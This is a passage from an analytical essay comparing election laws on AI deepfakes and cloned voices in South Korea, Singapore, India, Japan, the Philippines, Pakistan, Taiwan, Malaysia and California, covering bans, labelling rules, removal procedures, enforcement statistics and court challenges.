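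South Korean courts defend such limits partly on grounds of equality. In a 2013 decision that the commission quotes, the Constitutional Court said that campaigning without any time limit would favour richer candidates and could keep able young newcomers out. A defender of Article 82-8 can make the same argument about AI. India offers some support, since cloned calls there mostly served the established parties. But the argument only works where distribution costs money, and Takahiro Anno, the kind of newcomer the court described, reached Tokyo's voters with an avatar on YouTube.

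### Ten thousand deletions

The number of illegal AI items that South Korean officials detected rose from 388 in the 2024 general election to 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election, according to Ahn (2026) in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*. Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reports that before the 2026 local elections, the total number of deletion requests rose from 8,832 on 20 May to 10,319 a week later. That is just over 200 requests a day, and at the same pace the total would have reached about 11,800 by polling day.

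These figures do not show that the ban failed. The tools improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and the commission was looking harder, with a team of 440 people working on false information and defamation since December 2025. Without the ban there might have been many more such posts. But people still posted them despite the threat of prison, perhaps because many did not know they were committing a crime.

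Few went on to face one. By 20 May the commission had made two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation, and had issued 32 warnings. Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* reports that the police, who also take cases from elsewhere, had caught 51 people in 32 deepfake cases by the day after the vote. By 3 December, when the six-month time limit for these offences ran out, they had investigated 87 people and referred 26 to prosecutors, according to Choi's *Police investigate 8,192 people* (2026). After the presidential election, they had investigated 26 and referred three. Deepfake suspects made up about 1% of everyone the police investigated over the local elections, while smears and false statements of all kinds accounted for 31%.

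In practice, Article 82-8 works mostly as a rule for deleting posts. A defender might accept that, since the ban is meant to get fakes out of circulation before the vote and nobody wants to imprison thousands of supporters. Removals then matter more than prosecutions in judging the law, but nobody has published how many of the deleted posts would have misled voters.

Some deepfakes would have misled people only slightly. On 13 May 2026 a picture appeared on social media of a man seen from behind, carrying shopping bags through a traditional market in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket. He looked like Cho Kuk, the party's leader, who was standing in a by-election. Thousands of people had seen the picture by the time it turned out to be AI-generated, and Cho's campaign said it had not made it. People who believed the picture were misled only about whether Cho had made that trip to the market.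 The example still helps the case for a ban a little, because under a deception-based rule officials would have had to argue about whether a made-up market visit matters to voters.

An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that supporters regularly complain about officials interfering with posts made "out of fan support". Some politicians think it is unrealistic to police such posts one by one.

The commission also struggles to detect the most harmful material, because it cannot easily see what people share in closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Of the 32 deepfake cases the police had counted by 4 June, 16 involved video, 15 involved images and only one involved a voice. Voice clones are cheap, convincing and easy to pass on as a message, so they were probably not that rare, and officials probably found what people posted in public. The ban exists mainly because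 of people like the forger who sends a fake recording to a few neighbourhood chat groups the night before the vote, but he is harder to catch than a supporter who publishes a flattering picture under her own name.

Detection software does not solve the problem. The interior ministry and the National Forensic Service have built a model that the ministry says is about 92% accurate. If it misjudged 8% of both genuine and fake clips, then in a batch of 10,000 clips containing 100 fakes, it would catch 92 fakes and wrongly flag 792 genuine clips. Officials can reduce the false alarms by checking only suspicious clips, but a person would still need to review each result. The model also can only examine files it is given.

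The first complaint to end in a conviction did not depend on the ban. Park Seong-jin posted his fake TIME report before the ban period began, and the commission complained of false information spread through a deepfake. *First complaint over deepfake campaigning, guilty verdict* (Lee, 2026) reports that a court in Ulsan fined the deepfake's maker two million won, roughly $1,400. The fine is small, but under South Korean law a fine of one million won or more for an election offence, once final, normally bars the offender from standing for five years. An opponent of the ban could fairly argue that a rule against lying was enough here.

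The ban may deter organised campaigns most, since they have more to lose than individual supporters. In August 2026 police in South Gyeongsang province sought arrest warrants for four people over deepfake videos allegedly made for the governor's re-election campaign, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Police seek arrest warrants for four from Park Wan-su's camp* (2026). Three were current or former officials and the other ran a design company. Police suspect them of recruiting a video maker and providing lodging and pay, as Jeong (2026) reports in *Arrest warrants sought for former South Gyeongsang officials*. These are allegations, and the suspected payments would raise questions under election law even if the videos were not deepfakes.

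Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, expects the standards to settle as cases and court rulings accumulate over several elections. That is probably right, but candidates will have to run in those elections without knowing what the rules allow.

### Singapore's shorter and narrower ban

Singapore's parliament passed its own ban on 15 October 2024. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act applies from the day the president issues the writ for an election until polling closes. In the 2025 general election, that was from 15 April to 3 May, less than three weeks. This shorter window fits the argument about late fakes far better than South Korea's 90 days.

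A person commits the offence by publishing online election advertising that is digitally generated or manipulated, shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, and is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it. Because the Act covers digital manipulation whether or not it involves AI, it also applies to a recording that somebody has spliced by hand, which the South Korean article may miss. But it protects only candidates, including prospective candidates who have paid their deposit and agreed to be named before nomination day, so an advertisement in which an invented person praises a candidate would not break it.

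Beauty filters, lighting changes, and cartoons and memes that nobody would take for real are allowed. News reports by authorised news organisations and private messages are also exempt. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, told parliament that the ban would not cover closed chats among family or a few friends, but would cover large groups open to strangers. The government is at least candid about the limits of what it can see, and it accepts that some fakes will spread in private chats.

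Singapore's ban applies even when the candidate consents. A candidate who commissions a clone has still not said the words, so the clip meets the law's description just as a forgery does, and Teo said it did not matter whether the content was favourable or unfavourable to a candidate. The ban probably covers realistic dubbing too, which is a loss in a country with four official languages. The position on labels is less clear than in South Korea. If a caption across the screen says that Tan's voice is synthetic, few viewers could reasonably believe that she had spoken, so a lawyer might argue that the clip does not meet the test of realism, but a careful campaign would not rely on that argument.

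Enforcement relies heavily on the candidates. A candidate who finds a fake can ask the returning officer, who runs the election, to act, but must declare whether the recording is genuine. Knowingly making a false declaration can lead to a fine or the loss of the seat. This is a sensible answer to the liar's dividend, because it penalises candidates who knowingly call a genuine recording fake. The authorities can then order people to take content down and platforms to block it. Individuals who disobey face a fine of up to 1,000 Singapore dollars, up to a year in prison, or both, while a social media company can be fined up to 1 million Singapore dollars.

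There was little need for the new rule in the May 2025 election, which the governing People's Action Party won with 87 of 97 seats. No deepfake of a candidate became a major issue. In the campaign's best-known order, which did not concern AI, the authorities had Meta block Facebook posts by several foreigners, including two Malaysian politicians, whom they accused of trying to influence the vote.

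The ban may have deterred forgers, or Singapore may have had few of them to begin with. Since 2019 the government has had the power to order corrections of statements it considers false, and people were already cautious about what they posted. Only one election has been held under the Act, and there is nothing to compare it with, so the ban's effect can't be separated from that caution.

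## The case for allowing it with a label: India, Japan, the Philippines and Pakistan's draft

If Jennifer Wexton ran for office in Singapore, the country's ban would treat a speech in her cloned voice like a forgery. A labelling rule would let her use the clone as long as she told the audience the voice was cloned. India has chosen this approach, and Japan will follow in March 2027. The Philippines used a version of it in its 2025 elections, and Pakistan's election commission has drafted one.

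### Why a label might be enough

When a politician has approved a clone, the remaining risk is that voters will believe the politician recorded the message, learned Haryanvi or called them personally. A one-sentence label can correct that belief while still letting voters hear the message.

Labels are also easier to justify than bans under the Article 19 test, which requires a government to choose the least intrusive measure that works. Because a label only adds a few words to speech that a ban would remove, a government that prefers a ban has to explain why a label would not work.

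Supporters of labels can argue that a labelling rule has much of the convenience of a ban. An official who finds a realistic AI video of Mira Tan with no label can order its removal without asking who approved it or what viewers believed. A fake withdrawal announcement labelled "AI-generated" will fool fewer people, and an unlabelled one is plainly illegal. Most forgers will leave the label off and hope not to be caught, but they would ignore a ban as well. Both rules therefore mainly affect campaigns that obey the law, and voters gain little from stopping those campaigns from using a labelled clone. This argument is weaker if voters don't notice the label.

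Election law has long imposed similar duties, and few people regard them as censorship. India requires election posters and pamphlets to carry the names and addresses of their printer and publisher, and Japan requires people who campaign on websites to give contact details.

### India's three advisories

The Election Commission of India arrived at its labelling rule in stages. It issued the first of three advisories on 6 May 2024, the day before the third of the general election's seven rounds of voting, following directions from the Delhi High Court. This advisory, which TaxGuru (2024) reprints in full, did not mention labels. The Commission told parties not to publish synthetic material that "reasonably appears to be authentic" and dishonestly deceives recipients. If an illegal deepfake appeared on a party's own account, the party had to remove it within three hours and warn whoever was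 responsible.

Much of the letter listed existing laws. Fraudulently using another person's password or other "unique identification feature" carries up to three years in prison, as does forgery meant to damage a reputation. Publishing a false statement about a candidate's character, conduct or withdrawal is a "corrupt practice", for which a winning candidate can lose the seat. The withdrawal provision is relevant to deepfakes because those of Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum in Bangladesh falsely showed them withdrawing. AI was only one of several complaints. In its press note, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), the Commission also told parties to keep children out of campaigns and not to depict harm to animals.

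The second advisory, on 16 January 2025, introduced labels. ThePrint's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* reports that parties had to mark anything AI had generated or significantly altered as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content", and add a disclaimer to advertisements containing such material. Days earlier, according to Joy (2025), Delhi Police had opened a case against the Aam Aadmi Party, which then governed the city, over AI videos of Narendra Modi and his home minister, Amit Shah. Delhi Police answers to Shah's ministry, so the timing is unlikely to have reassured the opposition that officials would apply the rule evenly.

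Campaigns could still satisfy that advisory with tiny print. The third advisory, issued on 24 October 2025 during the Bihar campaign, set a minimum size. Its main terms, quoted in *Contaminating level-playing field* (Joy, 2025), require a label to be clear, prominent and legible, and to cover at least 10% of the visible display area. In a video, the label must sit at the top of the screen. On a phone, a full-width label would fill the top tenth of the screen, which is hard to miss.

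For audio, the label must cover the "initial 10% duration". This could mean that the notice must fill the first tenth of the recording, or only that it must come somewhere within that tenth, which is how Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) describes the rule. The difference is small for a one-minute call, where a tenth is six seconds and a short notice takes three or four. For a four-minute speech like Khan's, the first reading would require a 24-second disclaimer, long enough for many listeners to give up. Under either reading, somebody who joins late or receives a copy with the opening cut off hears no notice.

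The campaign must also name whoever generated the material, either in a caption or in the metadata (information stored inside the file). Few voters look at metadata, so a campaign can comply without most voters learning who made the material. Parties must keep internal records of all their AI-made campaign material, including who made it and when, and show them to the Commission on request. These records would help an investigator trace a clip, but the advisory does not require parties to record whether the person shown approved it.

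A separate clause forbids unlawful content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent, in a way reasonably likely to mislead voters. It protects the politician, in addition to the protection the label gives voters. Adding a label doesn't exempt a forged clip that is still likely to mislead. A labelled fan video of Tan would probably be allowed, since it misleads nobody. A personalised call that the candidate has approved satisfies the clause but still needs a notice at the start.

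The three-hour removal rule is less clear. As Joy quotes it, parties must take down "any instance" of synthetic or AI-altered material, or of misinformation, detected on their official accounts. Taken literally, that would include properly labelled clips, which would make the labels pointless. Storyboard18 takes the rule to cover only content that is misleading or breaks the advisory, which is presumably what the Commission meant.

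The Commission wanted labels because synthetic material can "masquerade as the truth" and lead people to wrong conclusions, according to a statement reproduced by LatestLY (2025). It issued the advisory under its constitutional power to supervise elections. That power does not let it create crimes, so a party that leaves out a label faces no fine or prison term for the omission itself. The Commission can reprimand politicians or bar them from campaigning for a few days, and older offences still apply to fraudulent or defamatory clips.

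Before the 2026 state election in Tamil Nadu, the state's chief electoral officer reminded campaigns that political advertisements on electronic and social media also needed official certification. Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* (2026) reports that recognised parties had to apply at least three days ahead and everyone else seven, and that officials would process applications within 48 hours. An independent who wants to advertise with a clone therefore has to plan a week ahead, while a recognised party can respond to the news in three days.

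India also has a silence period in the 48 hours before polls close, when campaigns may not display election matter in the area that is voting. In *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), the Election Commission of India reminded social media companies and broadcasters to observe it. The silence period works like a very short ban, but it covers all campaigning, however the material was made. It also partly addresses the worry about last-minute fakes, at least for campaigns that obey the law.

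According to the same press note, officials acted on more than 11,000 social media posts in the five weeks after the Commission announced elections in four states and the territory of Puducherry. They removed some and answered others with police reports, clarifications or rebuttals. The Indian total cannot be compared with South Korea's 10,510 deletion requests in 2025 because it covers every kind of violation, including posts that might cause disorder or that spread false stories about voting. The Commission did not publish a separate figure for AI.

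### Platforms as labellers

The advisories apply to parties, candidates and their representatives, not to anonymous forgers, so the Indian government has also placed duties on the companies that make and carry synthetic media. It amended its Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. The amendments apply all year and to all subjects, not only elections.

They cover audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered to seem real, and that show a person or event in a way people are likely to take as genuine. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) confirms that the definition includes voice cloning but excludes text, routine editing, and translation that leaves the substance of the original unchanged. A campaign could argue that the translation exclusion covers a speech by Modi dubbed into Tamil in his own cloned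 voice. Manoj Tiwari's 2020 videos would not qualify, because the firm had given him a new script.

Services that let people make or spread such material must ensure that lawful clips carry a clear and prominent label, with a spoken disclosure for audio. Where feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and display a label if it is. The government's draft, which came out two days before the Election Commission's third advisory, contained a similar 10% measure, but the final version dropped it. Campaigns must still meet the advisory's 10% requirement, which remains in force.

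A platform that fails to meet these duties may lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post. This is a much stronger incentive than anything in the advisories. But the rules depend on platforms being able to tell a clone from a recording, and detection tools sometimes did no better than chance on the fake audio of Khan calling for a boycott.

The amendments also cut the time for removing unlawful content after a government or court order from 36 hours to three. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told parliament in August 2026 that platforms now have two hours instead of 24 to act on complaints about impersonation (Prokerala, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026). A fake clip of a candidate withdrawing on the eve of a vote could therefore be removed before most voters woke up. But two hours is not long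 enough for a platform to find out whether a candidate approved a clip, so its safest course is to delete it.

According to DW, authorities can order removal under any Indian law, including those on public order, so the deadline applies to far more than deepfakes. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) reports that companies offering tools for synthetic media must warn users that misuse may lead to disclosure of their identity to the victim. That would help somebody in Nigar's position find the forger, but it would also worry a satirist targeting a minister.

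### Japan's label without a penalty

Japan's parliament passed its law on 13 July 2026. *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (AFP in The Star, 2026) links the law to claims that people attacked candidates with AI-made material during the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's 2025 leadership race and before the February 2026 parliamentary election. The law takes effect on 1 March 2027, in time for nationwide local elections that April, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* (2026).

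In Japan, anyone who distributes election material online must label it if it contains AI-made or AI-altered images or video, whether or not they are a candidate or work for one. A summary by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists two exemptions. One is for changes that most people would consider trivial, which presumably covers brightening a photograph. The other is for illustrations and animations that nobody is likely to mistake for real footage. Under the second exemption, Prabowo Subianto's cartoon would need no label, and neither would a plainly animated avatar that answers voters' questions.

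The summary mentions only images and video, so a cloned voice on its own appears to need no label. The fake recording of Ko Wen-je and the forged boycott call did not need AI-altered pictures, and a personalised phone call has no pictures at all. Khan's victory speech is a harder case because the party laid a synthetic voice over genuine film. A Japanese campaign that did the same could argue that AI had not altered the picture. This gap is serious because audio is easier to fake than video.

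Other parts of the law partly fill the gap. People who use the internet in connection with an election have a duty not to harm its fairness by publishing falsehoods about candidates or distorting the facts, and this covers audio as well as video. Large platforms must take steps to reduce the harm from such material and report on those steps each year, following guidelines from the minister. The law also lifts the special limits on who may send campaign emails, so supporters will be able to email labelled clips as well as post them.

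None of the new duties carries a penalty, so Japanese media questioned whether the law would work, according to The Star. The business newspaper Nikkei suggested that the government wanted to avoid the friction that EU fines on platforms have caused with Washington. Officials spoke of balancing free speech with fair elections.

A duty without a penalty can still be useful. Parties and broadcasters usually follow election rules because breaking them is embarrassing, and a volunteer who forgets a caption will not end up in court. Worse conduct is already a crime in Japan, where publishing falsehoods about a candidate to stop them from winning carries up to four years in prison. The law is weakest against people who post anonymously, because they don't risk embarrassment, and Japan depends on platforms choosing to act against them.

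### Registration in the Philippines

The Philippine Commission on Elections set stricter rules before the midterm elections of 12 May 2025. Its Resolution No. 11064, adopted in September 2024, required candidates, parties and their campaign teams to register their official social media accounts, websites and other online campaign channels, and to disclose the use of AI in their campaign material. The commission later amended the resolution to exempt private supporters from registering their own accounts.

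The Philippine resolution treats the misuse of AI for disinformation as an election offence, punishable under the country's main election code by one to six years in prison and loss of the right to hold public office. The maximum prison term is close to South Korea's seven years, but a Philippine candidate can avoid punishment by disclosing the clone.

An official register of candidates' accounts helps voters confirm who sent a message, which an AI label does not do. Voters in Pakistan could trust the denial of the fake boycott call because they knew the account it came from. A register makes a similar check possible for every candidate, including those whose accounts voters don't already know. It would also have made it harder for Khan's party to disown his account in court two years later. However, it gives the authorities a list of channels to block, which is a small risk in most democracies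 but a large one for an opposition that the state is trying to silence.

### Pakistan's draft

The Election Commission of Pakistan published its proposals in October 2026 and asked for comments by 20 November. They would amend the 2023 codes of conduct for parties, the media and election observers. The main proposal would require a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" on campaign material that AI has generated or substantially altered, including synthetic voices, according to Geo News. Calls and messages in a cloned voice would need the disclosure at the beginning. Parties and candidates would have to keep a record of all their AI-made campaign material and give the commission full details on request.

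Media organisations and social media influencers would have to label AI-made election material too. They could use AI to translate, present or analyse the news as long as they told their audience and took responsibility for its accuracy. If a regulator found an unlabelled or misleading item, it could direct the outlet or platform to remove it or relabel it correctly. The relabelling option is a good idea that the Indian advisories lack, because an honest clip with a missing label is easy to correct and can then stay available.

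Khan's cloned speeches could probably have met these requirements. His party captioned them as AI, though the caption on the first one appeared only intermittently. The draft would still let a jailed politician speak through a clone, while a campaign-period ban would prevent this in the weeks that matter most.

Other clauses would make Khan's position less secure. One would bar parties from publishing AI material that misrepresents a person's words, so somebody might claim that he had never approved the script. His party could answer only with its own account of shorthand notes and lawyers' visits. The commission that withdrew the party's election symbol before the 2024 vote would decide the matter. The duty to hand over records might also expose the people who carried messages out of the jail.

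The most troubling clause forbids deepfakes that give a false, derogatory or defamatory picture of candidates, party leaders and their supporters, election officials, judges, members of the armed forces or other state officials. The Express Tribune's *ECP proposes 12 amendments to regulate AI, curb misuse in elections* (2026) describes it as also covering material that ridicules them. A label would be no defence, so a plainly marked AI sketch of a general dancing on a ballot box would break the rule for being derogatory, even though it deceives nobody.

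A ban on forged statements by judges or generals is easy to defend, because voters might act on a fake announcement. A ban on ridicule is harder to defend, because the UN Human Rights Committee, in the same general comment that sets out the Article 19 test, tells states not to prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. Pakistan has joined the treaty, and the army's role in politics is one of the main things its parties argue about. The commission could keep the useful part of the clause by deleting "derogatory" and everything about ridicule, since the draft separately forbids material likely to deceive voters.

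### How the rules differ

| Rule | Cloned voice without pictures | Who must label | If the label is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, election advisory (October 2025) | Covered, with a notice in the first 10% | Parties, candidates and their representatives | No penalty of its own; removal from party accounts |
| India, IT Rules (February 2026) | Covered, with a spoken disclosure | Platforms and providers of AI tools | Possible loss of safe harbour |
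| Japan (from March 2027) | Apparently not covered | Anyone who distributes the material online | No penalty |
| Philippines (2025 elections) | Covered as campaign material | Candidates, parties and campaign teams | Possible election offence |
| Pakistan (draft) | Covered, with a notice at the start of calls | Parties, candidates, media and influencers | Removal or relabelling; "appropriate action" by regulators |

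Rules that apply only to campaigns are easy to enforce because a party can be found and has a reputation to protect. But they don't cover a stranger who uses a new account to post a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn. Japan's duty applies to that stranger but carries no penalty, while India's IT Rules apply through the platform. India's combination of rules is the most complete as written, and also gives officials the most power to have content deleted quickly.

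Indonesia has instead restricted the pictures candidates use to present themselves in campaigns. On 2 January 2025 its Constitutional Court ruled that these must be original and recent, and must not be excessively manipulated with AI. The ruling followed an election in which Prabowo's cartoon appeared widely. It applies to candidates' own images, so their consent makes no difference, and the court did not offer a label as an alternative. Of these countries, Indonesia has come closest to Rumman Chowdhury's view that flattering fakes deserve attention too. The rule's reach depends on how "excessively" is interpreted. Smoothing out a few wrinkles is probably allowed, but making a candidate look twenty years younger may not be.

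The Indian, Japanese and Pakistani labels show voters that AI made a clip, but fail to show whether the person in it approved the words. Tan's authorised video and a supporter's guess at what she might have said could both carry the same "AI-Generated" banner. The caption on Khan's first speech, which mentioned his notes, gave voters more information than any of these rules would require.

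## The case for punishing only deception, or for no special rule

Those labels leave out whether the person in a clip agreed to it. Under a deception-based rule, only that consent and whether the clip misleads people matter. Supporters of such rules see nothing wrong with a machine reading out words that a candidate has approved. They think the law should ban only fooling voters and taking somebody's voice without permission. Under such a law, Mira Tan could publish her approved video on the last day of the campaign, and her rival's forgery would be illegal all year.

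Some critics of deepfake laws want no special rule. They argue that defamation, fraud and election law already cover the harm, and that a law aimed at a technology will restrict lawful speech. Like those who would punish only deception, they would leave authorised synthetic speech alone, so the two camps differ mainly over whether forgeries need their own law. Taiwan has had such a law since 2023. In the United States, a federal judge has struck down two that California passed.

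The main attraction of a deception-based rule is that it requires nothing of honest campaigns. It would have allowed Imran Khan's captioned speeches and punished only whoever forged his boycott call. It also does well under the Article 19 test, because it restricts little beyond the speech that causes the harm. But someone has to decide, for each clip, what is false and who agreed to what. South Korea and Singapore chose bans partly to spare officials that job.

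### How Taiwan's removal procedure works

Taiwan's legislature amended its election laws in May 2023, eight months before a presidential election. Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act now gives candidates a way to have deepfakes of themselves taken down. *Changhua prosecutors warn of disinformation and AI deepfakes before the vote* (Lin Ming-yu, 2026) reports a county police chief's explanation of the steps.

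Candidates who find their voice or image faked apply to the police for a forensic examination. If the police confirm the fake, the candidate sends the broadcaster or platform the results and a written request for removal, with a copy to the election commission. The company then has two days to remove the clip or restrict access to it, and must normally keep the material for six months. The Central Election Commission can fine companies that don't comply, according to Eddy Lin, who has pressed the commission to publish its records on the law.

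Only the person shown can start the procedure, so nobody has to prove consent. If Tan approved her video, she has no reason to complain, and her rivals cannot get it removed by calling it a deepfake. Officials do not have to find out who wrote the script.

The same arrangement gives voters no way to complain. A politician will not complain about a personalised call in his own voice, no matter how many people think he rang them himself. Nobody could have used the arrangement against the newsreader who praised Park Seong-jin in Ulsan, because the newsreader was invented.

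People who spread falsehoods to make a candidate lose also risk up to five years in prison, or seven if the falsehood is a deepfake, according to SET News's *Ten days to the vote* (2026). Changhua's prosecutors say that harsh opinions are legal, and that a false statement about a candidate is a crime only if somebody spreads it to affect the result and it could cause harm. They also consider whether the person made a reasonable effort to check it.

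### Three years without a request

By May 2026 the commission had received no removal requests under Article 51-3. Eddy Lin contrasts this with Taiwan's separate laws on sexual and scam deepfakes, which people do use. He thinks the free-speech safeguards that the legislature added have made the election law largely ineffective.

The law covers only candidates, people who plan to stand, and both sides in a recall vote. Its protection starts with the official election notice, which was too late for the fake recording of Ko Wen-je, and ends the day before voting. It therefore doesn't cover polling day, which is when Abdullah Nahid Nigar had to deny that she had withdrawn in Bangladesh.

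The definition is also vague. It covers material that "convincingly performs speech and actions that are not those of the actual person", but the law gives no standard for "convincingly", so the police decide whether a clip is a deception or a joke. The quarrel over a parody of President Lai's voice in July 2026 showed how political that decision can become.

Finally, Article 51-3 requires the police to confirm that a clip is fake before a candidate can demand its removal, and they could not confirm this for the 2023 hotel video of the vice premier, Cheng Wen-tsan. Cheng was not standing for election, so he could not have used the procedure, but it would not have helped a candidate in the same position. Detection software estimates whether a machine made a clip, so it cannot help someone embarrassed by a genuine video of a lookalike, as Narendra Modi was.

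The strict standard is meant to stop politicians from having real recordings deleted in the last week of a campaign on their word alone. Palanivel Thiagarajan, the Indian minister who blamed AI for a clip that experts judged authentic, would presumably have asked for such a deletion.

Another possible reason nobody used the law is that a candidate can report a clip to the platform, deny it on Facebook and call a press conference in one afternoon, without involving the police.

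### The local elections of November 2026

Taiwan's local elections on 28 November 2026 were the first in which candidates are known to have used Article 51-3. Before the elections, the opposition worried that demand for forensic checks would be too high. Hsu Hsin-ying, a Kuomintang legislator running for magistrate of Hsinchu County, pointed out in July that only the national Criminal Investigation Bureau had the software to examine deepfakes. She told the interior minister's officials that candidates would go to their local police station, which could do nothing, and that a hundred cases a day in the last week would jam the system (Li Ying-ju, 2026, *Loophole in forensic checks of "AI deepfake smears"*).

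She also objected to new police teams on disinformation. Prosecutors and judges can take months to separate fair comment from malicious falsehood, and she doubted that local officers could do so in a few hours. She feared that the police would be used to suppress one side.

At the end of August the digital ministry opened a website through which candidates with a forensic report could have platforms notified quickly. Its best result came in November, when Meta removed a fake of the voice of Puma Shen, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, 73 minutes after the report. SET News's *AI deepfake of Puma Shen's voice* (2026) attributes the figure to his campaign. It presumably excludes the time the police needed for the forensic examination.

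A paid video targeted Chen Su-yueh, the party's candidate for magistrate in Changhua, using a voice like hers to boast that she could win the election lying down. At a press conference on 10 September, her campaign showed a police receipt, brought four lawyers and gave platforms two days to remove the video (Tseng 2026, *Chen Su-yueh's headquarters sues over AI deepfake video*).

On 3 December the Interior Ministry published its totals. The bureau had examined 21 suspected deepfakes during the election period, 13 of them connected with election law. ETTV America's *More than 1,712 people referred over vote-buying* (2026) reports that only two of the 13 came from candidates who paid for an examination under Article 51-3. The other 11 probably came from ordinary criminal investigations. Roughly 19,100 people stood for office, so about one in 10,000 used the procedure, and the jam that Hsu predicted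 did not happen.

Demand was lacking even though there were many fakes. The BBC and The Reporter, a Taiwanese investigative outlet, found a network linked to China that had published more than 500 fake videos about the ruling party since May 2025, as summarised in Hung (2026), *BBC and The Reporter expose China's use of AI deepfakes*. The videos had tens of millions of views, just over half of them in the four months before the vote. The rest came too early for Article 51-3 to protect anyone, because the official notice comes at most about 120 days before the vote.

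The law also did not protect many of the network's targets, such as President Lai and his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen, who were not candidates. One false story claimed that Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war. Other videos were plain mockery, such as one of Lai in a McDonald's uniform, and hardly anyone can have mistaken them for real footage.

Shen was covered, and he was the worst affected. The most widely shared fake put his face on a man taking drugs. By 8 November, fact-checkers had established that it was a deepfake, according to Radio Free Asia's *Fact-checkers expose AI deepfake in Taipei mayoral race* (2026). Shen denied that the video was real and went to court. He lost the election, but his party rarely wins Taipei, so his defeat is weak evidence of the video's effect. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) cites experts who think that disinformation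 can erode trust in democracy even when it does not change votes.

The ministry now wants more power to remove content. Platforms have no legal duty to take down false posts that are not deepfakes, and of 57 items the police reported to them, 27 were gone by 3 December. The ministry plans to study identity checks for social media users and a compulsory removal procedure for disinformation, modelled on the one for deepfakes. Chang Jung-hsin, head of the National Police Agency, noted that the election law's deepfake provisions cover only audio and video, and suggested that they might need to cover text and images (Lin Chih-chien, 2026, *Police handle 316 election disinformation cases*).

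Adding images makes sense, because a forged photograph can do the same damage as a forged video. Text is different, because a false sentence about a candidate's record has none of the signs of machine generation that an examiner can look for in a recording. The police would have to decide whether the sentence was true, which is the situation Hsu warned of. None of the ideas the ministry listed would lengthen the protected period, cover people who are not candidates or make examinations free.

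### The law that already exists

Those who want no special rule can point out that Taiwan relied mainly on its older laws to deal with election disinformation in 2026. The police handled 316 cases and referred 249 people to prosecutors. One man who reposted a fake photograph of Shen admitted doing so and received a two-year deferred prosecution, on condition that he attend legal education sessions, according to Focus Taiwan's *Man who reposted fake photo of Puma Shen granted deferred prosecution* (2026). The case dates from October, before the vote, and concerned a still image, to which Article 51-3 may not apply.

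Taiwan's prosecutors had shown how much existing law could do. In a 2023 case study, *AI-generated or deepfake audio, images and text that harm fair elections*, the Supreme Prosecutors Office considered what crimes might be involved in Taiwan if someone made a fake like the AI picture of a Pentagon explosion that briefly moved American share prices. The possible offences included election falsehoods, threats that alarm the public and market manipulation, none of which depends on the tool the offender used.

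On this view, the penalty for deceiving voters should not depend on the tool used. A voter fooled by a hired impersonator is just as misled as one fooled by a voice clone. A rule that singles out AI also invites arguments about definitions, such as South Korea's distinction between manual Photoshop edits and edits made with Photoshop's AI functions, which have nothing to do with whether anyone lied.

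The standard American example is a January 2024 call that imitated President Joe Biden and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans magician made the audio in 20 minutes for one dollar. The consultant who hired him soon faced a $6 million federal fine and 13 felony charges, neither of which required a new deepfake law. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of the criminal charges in June 2025, so the example is less clear-cut than it seemed in 2024.

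Malaysia has announced no election rules on synthetic media. On 18 July 2026 its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched PMX AI, an avatar that looks and sounds like him. It answers the public's questions on WhatsApp and gathers voters' opinions. The software company Zetrix AI built it for his party. In Fulcrum's *Two Anwars on the Ballot?* (2026), Nuurrianti Jalli, a media researcher, argues that the lack of rules is dangerous. General laws allow officials to act against unlawful content only after it appears, and campaigns last about two weeks. A pending cybercrime bill would require proof of intent, purpose and consequence. Nobody has settled which agency would decide, in the last 48 hours, whether a clip was misleading voters. Jalli recommends disclosure rules like those of the Philippines.

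### California's two laws

American courts have given the argument about lawful speech its strongest support. In 2024 California passed two laws on election deepfakes, both broader than the one South Korean lawmakers had cited. AB 2839 let candidates, election officials and any voter who received a "materially deceptive" deepfake sue whoever distributed or reposted it. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material. Governor Gavin Newsom had called for AB 2839 after Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a satirical video with altered audio of Kamala Harris. Kohls challenged the laws in court.

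Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, California's election deepfake law, in October 2024. He accepted that deepfakes posed significant risks but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (*Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law AB 2839 Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2024). In August 2025 he struck down the whole law, finding that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker and was not the least restrictive way to protect elections (*Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, Daily Journal, 2025). In his view, the law compelled speech as well as censoring it, because satirists could post deepfakes only if they labelled them (*California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'*, Bloomberg Law, 2025).

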